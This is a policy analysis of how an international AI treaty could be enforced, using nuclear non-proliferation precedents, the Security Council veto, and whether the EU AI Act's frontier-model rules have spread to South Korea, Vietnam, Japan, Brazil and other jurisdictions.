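The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out escalating responses. Except in emergencies, governments would begin with trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes, travel bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any party could take what the draft calls protective actions against countries inside or outside the treaty, including hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting government would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the operation to gain territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

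Yudkowsky and Soares support the same last resort, but want governments to give clear warnings so they rarely have to use it. Their example is a coalition of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, whose leaders all believe that their survival depends on nobody building a superintelligence. A leader outside the coalition who did not share its fears would probably still not test it.

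This is a plausible way to stop a smaller country, but much less so if the violator belongs to the coalition. A promise not to retaliate depends on the relationship between the two governments, which would be at its worst just after one had bombed the other's data centres. The legal basis is doubtful too. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and most international lawyers would extend that no further than an imminent attack. A training run doesn't qualify as either unless governments agree beforehand to treat it that way.

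Governments have used force to stop nuclear programmes, but only against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex but held back, partly because millions of people in Seoul were within range of North Korean artillery.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nuclear history is the best evidence of what happens after a country breaks an agreement, because these three countries had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors.

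| Country | Who detected the violation | How late | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, with help from intelligence | About nine years after secret enrichment work began | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | IAEA laboratories and American satellites in 1992 | One to three years | A temporary freeze, then withdrawal in 2003 and a nuclear test in 2006 |
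| Iran | Intelligence agencies and an exile group, which made it public in 2002 | About 17 years after enrichment work began | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal that collapsed, and air strikes |

After Israel destroyed its reactor, Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year and found nothing wrong, but they looked only at the buildings and material Iraq had declared. Scientists were working on enrichment elsewhere on the same site. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. That June, acting on intelligence, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

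Iraq's programme showed the risk of relying on declared sites and led the IAEA to introduce a stronger inspection agreement in 1997. The inspectors' later success is harder to copy, because few governments accept unlimited inspections unless they have just lost a war. Iraq also shows the danger of wrong accusations. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming among other things that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Inspectors had found no sign of this before the war, and American investigators found no active programme afterwards.

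Detection worked well in North Korea. The country told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, and only once. Lab analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times, and American satellite images revealed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the agency asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and under a 1994 deal it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

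That deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of a separate, secret effort to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. It tested a bomb in October 2006, 14 years after the laboratory results. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea has since tested five more bombs. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a finished enrichment plant inside a complex that satellites had watched for years.

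For most of that time, other governments knew what North Korea was doing, but those that wanted to stop it had no penalty that was both severe enough to work and safe enough to use. The freeze eventually failed, but it did halt the country's known plutonium production for eight years.

Iran began developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985. An exile opposition group publicly revealed a large underground plant at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited early the next year. The agency's board did not declare that Iran had broken its obligations until September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching for some time.

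Iran is also the best test case for sabotage. Around 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A 2015 agreement then cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent and gave inspectors much wider access, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran was keeping to the main limits when Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018, and it began to exceed them the next year.

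Force set Iran's nuclear programme back, but it also did serious harm and made what remained harder to monitor. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States later went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz fell significantly, according to CBS News.

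A strike on a data centre would have the same drawback. It would destroy the chips, but the attackers might not know whether someone had copied the model, and the government they had bombed would be unlikely to let inspectors check. The more serious difference from nuclear programmes is speed. Those programmes took years to produce a bomb, so even slow enforcement had some chance of success. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete more than fifty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 52 months, the time between the disclosure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions.

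### The Security Council veto

The Security Council is the only international body that can order every country to impose sanctions, and it can also authorise military force. A decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself, because the rule that a country must abstain when it is a party to a dispute covers only votes on settling disputes peacefully.

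The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so each could veto any punishment for breaking a limit. The Council could act against another country if none of its five permanent members used its veto, as when it sanctioned North Korea and Iran in 2006. That agreement can disappear when relations worsen. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

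Diplomats found one way around the problem in the Iran agreement of 2015. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any of the governments that had made the deal with Iran could report a serious violation. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single veto could block that vote. The veto, which usually lets one country block sanctions, could therefore be used to restore them, and no other country could prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the UN restored its sanctions that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

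An AI treaty could use the same procedure against smaller countries. If the United States and China agreed on penalties before anyone cheated, neither could later veto them to protect a friendly government. They may have enough common interest to agree. Even at the September summit, where Trump refused to slow down American AI, both governments called on Iran to keep its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

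They would be much less likely to accept automatic penalties against themselves, and even if they did, neither could rely on the UN to enforce them. If one cheated, the other would have to respond with its own trade restrictions, sabotage or threats, or resume its own AI development. Resuming would be the easiest response and would punish the violator by denying it a lead, but it would also restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

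## Has European AI law spread to other countries?

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to other countries because companies want to sell in Europe. Its appeal is that companies and parliaments adopt the rules voluntarily, without a treaty between rivals or a Security Council vote. The AI Act has been law for more than two years, long enough to look for signs of this effect.

Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes four things that people call the spread of EU law. An EU law can apply directly to foreign companies, other parliaments can imitate it, companies can follow it where no law obliges them to, and negotiators can write its standards into international agreements. The Act's text determines how far it applies directly, but evidence of the other three has to come from foreign laws, company practice and treaties.

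### Companies that cite the Act

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of what 2,973 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. But few companies cite it at all. Only 13 per cent have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those mention the Act:

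2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 ≈ 205 companies, or 7 per cent of the total

205 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies outside the EU, or 3 per cent of the total

About a third of those 96 are American, and nearly 40 per cent are in information technology. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

Companies can cite the Act without complying with it. They write these disclosures themselves, and their practice often lags behind what they disclose. Only 12.4 per cent of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. The Act also binds any company whose AI systems are used in the EU, although Hajdari describes the foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. An American firm that mentions the Act may therefore just be describing its duties to European customers. To demonstrate a Brussels effect,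 researchers would have to show that the firm follows the same rules for its American customers.

Nearly all of these companies use AI but do not build frontier models. The EU's code of practice is better evidence for the developers that do. Microsoft and most other leading American developers have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

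*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides of a dispute over whether signing the code changes what a company does outside Europe. One side argues that signatories will follow the code everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Christoph replies that a developer can easily divide the paperwork, giving the EU a full risk assessment and everyone else a short summary. Both are probably right, in which case people outside Europe would get a safer model but their governments would learn little about it.

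The code may also have changed companies' behavior less than the list of signatories suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, a year before the code existed, so the EU partly wrote down what the leading companies were already doing.

Other companies have treated Europe as a separate market. Google launched its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data-protection regulator had raised questions. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, a delay Apple blamed on EU competition law. Meta's licences for Llama 4 and for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 exclude people and companies based in the EU.

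These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition and only partly about AI rules, but they show that companies can leave Europe out. Meta's case is the most informative because the company published its models' weights. The licence limited who could lawfully use the models in Europe, but it did not stop them from being built or spreading.

### Four countries compared with the EU

The table compares the AI Act with three foreign laws and one bill.

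| | Status | Duties for the most capable models | Compute threshold | Power to inspect or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can test models and order their withdrawal |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to a minister | 10²⁶ FLOP, with two further conditions | Investigations and corrective orders, after a grace period |
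| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | None of their own, since duties depend on likely harm | None | Checks before sale for listed systems, sample audits for others |
| Japan | In force since September 2025 | Voluntary guidance | None | The government can investigate and advise, without penalties |
| Brazil | Bill, awaiting a committee opinion | Developers would have to assess and test their models | None | Officials could suspend a system's development or use |

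South Korea's rules for frontier models come closest to the EU's. In the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, 김 (2026) explains that the country's safety duties apply only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU presumes systemic risk based on compute alone.

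These differences affect which models each law covers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both. When South Korea's law took effect, the government believed that no model anywhere met its criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. If Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right, the law's two extra conditions exempted Grok 4 even though it exceeded the compute threshold.

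Enforcement is also light. For at least the first year, officials will not investigate or penalise companies. After that, a company that ignores a corrective order can be fined at most 30 million won, about $20,000. Alphabet's maximum fine under the AI Act is more than €9 billion. A more useful provision requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that it currently applies to OpenAI and Google. The representative gives officials in Seoul someone to question, but cannot give them access to data centres in the United States.

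Vietnam borrowed a different part of the AI Act, the approach of regulating systems by risk, and officials drafted its law in just three months (Le, 2026, *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*). The strictest of the law's three tiers, high-risk, covers systems that could seriously harm people or national security, and the government has listed 46 of them (Viet Nam News, 2026, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*). Some high-risk systems must pass an assessment before they go on sale, and officials can audit samples of medium-risk ones (Massmann, 2026, *Vietnam*). This scheme would not single out a powerful model with no assigned use, however much compute went into it.

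The Vietnamese law goes further than its model, the EU AI Act, in two respects. It applies to research and development, most of which the AI Act exempts. According to the English text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, it also counts an event as a serious incident if the event is "likely to cause" significant damage, including to cybersecurity, whereas the EU's definition requires actual harm. An intrusion like the one into the Australian Medicare portal would therefore fit the Vietnamese definition better than the European one.

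Japan chose not to follow the EU. Its AI law relies on principles and cooperation, and its government says it wants to avoid "excessive regulation", according to *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* (Kamath and Teevan, 2025). Informal pressure gives government guidance more weight than the legal text suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Companies that supply generative AI to the government must also pass checks before release and after a major update, but developers that don't sell to the government can avoid these checks.

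Brazil's bill, the most ambitious of the four texts, passed the Senate in December 2024 but has stalled in the lower house. On 5 November 2026, the lower house was still waiting for the committee's opinion and had not scheduled a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Any amendment would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of its rules would start 730 days after publication, so even if Brazil enacted it at the beginning of 2027, they would not apply until 2029.

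### Twenty jurisdictions and 382 provisions

Four countries are a small sample, but the pattern looks similar in a larger one. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

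The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, so governments largely agree on which subjects to cover, but they differ on whether to make the rules binding. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Brazil's binding rules deal with courts, elections and crime. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, none of which imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

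Only the EU and South Korea impose duties based on a property of the model itself, such as its training compute. Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether South Korean developers have a binding duty to test their models. They say in their summary that no such duty exists outside the EU, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the South Korean law as one. Either way, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions can compel a frontier developer to test its models.

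Of the prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. None sets a level of capability at which it takes effect, and 56 per cent do not assign anyone to look for violations. Officials can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has misused the system, which is too late if nobody can control the model.

The researchers built the categories for these counts partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They chose the countries deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world, and they did not include Vietnam. They recorded what is written in the documents, not what officials do. They also left out defence and national security, so even a perfect score would not cover military projects.

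### What happened with privacy law

Supporters of the Brussels effect often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Multinationals found it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere, and countries including Brazil, Japan and Mauritius passed laws inspired by it, as Kamath and Teevan describe.

Foreign governments had a reason to copy the GDPR. If the European Commission decides that a country's privacy law is good enough, companies can freely send Europeans' personal data there. Kenya has been working towards such a decision. The AI Act offers no comparable benefit to governments that copy its rules on frontier models.

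Even with that incentive, privacy practices spread less than the law did. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) examined 525 of the world's most popular websites from servers in ten countries, two of them in the EU. It recorded which sites asked for consent to tracking and how many advertising and analytics companies each site contacted. Of the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries, 119 (28 per cent) showed a consent banner in every country, and 97 showed none in any of them.

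About 310 of the 420 sites showed a banner to a visitor in Germany. So when a site's owner had already built a banner for Europeans, the chance that it appeared in all ten countries was only:

119 ÷ 310 ≈ 38 per cent

Europeans also got more privacy. The same sites made half as many tracking connections for visitors in Germany or Spain as for visitors in the other eight countries. Yu and colleagues call this a "moderate Brussels effect" but conclude that EU law mainly protects people inside the EU.

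South Korea shows that a copied rule can achieve little. Like the GDPR, its privacy law requires consent before tracking. Some 76 per cent of the most popular Korean sites contacted at least one tracking company, but only 1.8 per cent displayed a consent banner. The researchers suspect widespread violations, and a gap that large is hard to explain otherwise, although banners are an imperfect measure of compliance because a site can show one and ignore the answer.

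Compliance with privacy law is also easier to check. The researchers needed only ten rented servers to see what the websites were doing, but no outsider can check in the same way whether a developer assessed a model's risks before training it. If websites break a copied privacy rule that anyone with a browser can test, copied rules about work inside a laboratory will need a much stronger regulator.

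### A European treaty open to others

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Eleven non-members helped negotiate it, including five from Latin America but none from Africa. China has not signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature alone does not bind a country.

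Parties to the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report on what they have done, but the convention has no inspectors. It does not single out general-purpose models or address loss of control or help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so Schwab and colleagues did not include it among the rules they mapped. The convention also excludes national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects national security, and largely exempts research on unreleased systems.

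The convention may even make other countries less likely to copy the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European policy, reports that Switzerland has decided against copying the Act and plans to implement the convention by adjusting existing laws. Norway is putting the AI Act into its own law, but it already belongs to the EU's single market and adopts most of the market's rules.

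### American pressure and European delay

A government that copies EU rules risks a dispute with Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on, and limit American chip exports to, countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, in a joint statement on trade, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American firms. South Korea is waiting for 260,000 Nvidia chips, so it would have a lot to lose if Trump limited exports.

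South Korea passed its lenient AI law in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot explain everything. That pressure is more likely to affect what happens next, such as whether Seoul starts investigating American developers when the grace period ends. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even for the EU. He advises countries without such developers to regulate how people use AI, but not how developers build it.

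The EU has also made its AI law a weaker example for other countries. In November 2025, after European industry had asked for a delay to the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. 127 civil-society groups called the package a historic rollback of digital rights. Kamath and Teevan ask what countries such as Brazil, Kenya and India should conclude when the EU postpones large parts of its main AI law while they are writing their own.

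The delay did not affect the duties of frontier developers, which matter most for dangerous AI, but another change did. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on every developer, and by July 2026 the EU had no formal standard for general-purpose models. The detailed instructions for assessing catastrophic risks therefore bind only companies that chose to sign the code. A country that copied the Act word for word would get the general duties but not those instructions.

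### Imitation or parallel learning?

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. In 2025, CEPA found that few countries had copied the Act, and blamed its complexity, its early timing and the cost of checks before launch. It also noted that many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI, whereas nearly all had wanted to protect privacy. Kamath and Teevan think the Brussels effect is changing rather than disappearing. They want the EU to write common standards with India, Brazil and Japan as equal partners.

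CEPA's count is out of date because Vietnam has since passed an AI law, but CEPA's conclusion still holds for frontier models. Other countries have adopted the EU's vocabulary and risk tiers, but only South Korea has adopted rules like the EU's for the most capable models, and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP matches California's law rather than the EU's. This pattern fits Bradford's theory less well than it fits Crum's prediction that regulators would learn from one another.

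On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, admit independent evaluators and report incidents rapidly. The plan has no draft text, threshold or starting date yet, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). These duties resemble the EU's, but the government announced them alongside a review of OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Albanese called Australia "a first mover", as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports. The intrusion may have done more to prompt the plan than the EU's example did.

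### Would a copied law find a secret project?

Suppose Singapore copied the AI Act in full, and a company there trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without telling anyone. Singapore would have one major advantage over the EU, because the data centre would be in its territory and its police could enter and cut the power.

The copied text would give them little reason to. Like the EU law, it would exempt most research before release, leave it in dispute whether purely internal use is covered, and give the regulator no way to search for an unreported training run.

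Singapore could fix this by changing the text to cover development, as Vietnam's law does, and to require data-centre operators to report any customer who reserves enough chips for a very large training run. That would help against a private company. But this would be Singapore's own inspection law, and a company's sales in Europe would give it no reason to follow that law outside Singapore.

None of these rules reach a state-run project, because the AI Act, the South Korean and Vietnamese laws and the Council of Europe's convention all make exceptions for defence or national security. Lawmakers outside the EU have copied this exemption more closely than the rules for frontier models. Removing it would change little, because a government running a secret project would also employ the regulator.

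Geography also limits this method. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and neither is copying the AI Act. Even if every other country copied it, their regulators could question American and Chinese companies that wanted to sell there, but could not enter the buildings where those companies train their models.

A shared template can still supply some of what a stronger scheme would need, starting with a common definition. The European and South Korean thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a developer can be in the strictest category in the EU but not in South Korea, and a treaty would have to settle on one number.

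Reporting duties would help with accidents at companies that obey the law. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, according to 김. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If Australia had a rule with the same deadline that covered such intrusions, the news would have come by about 15 August instead of 10 September. If many countries had such rules, an international office could compare the reports and notice the same failure in several companies' models. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in their sample.

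Trained people may be the most valuable part. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an institute or office that can evaluate AI models, although only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. An international inspectorate would need the same skills, and Belfield's proposed agency would grow out of such institutes. Their staff could learn to examine frontier models years before they had to inspect a data centre under a treaty.
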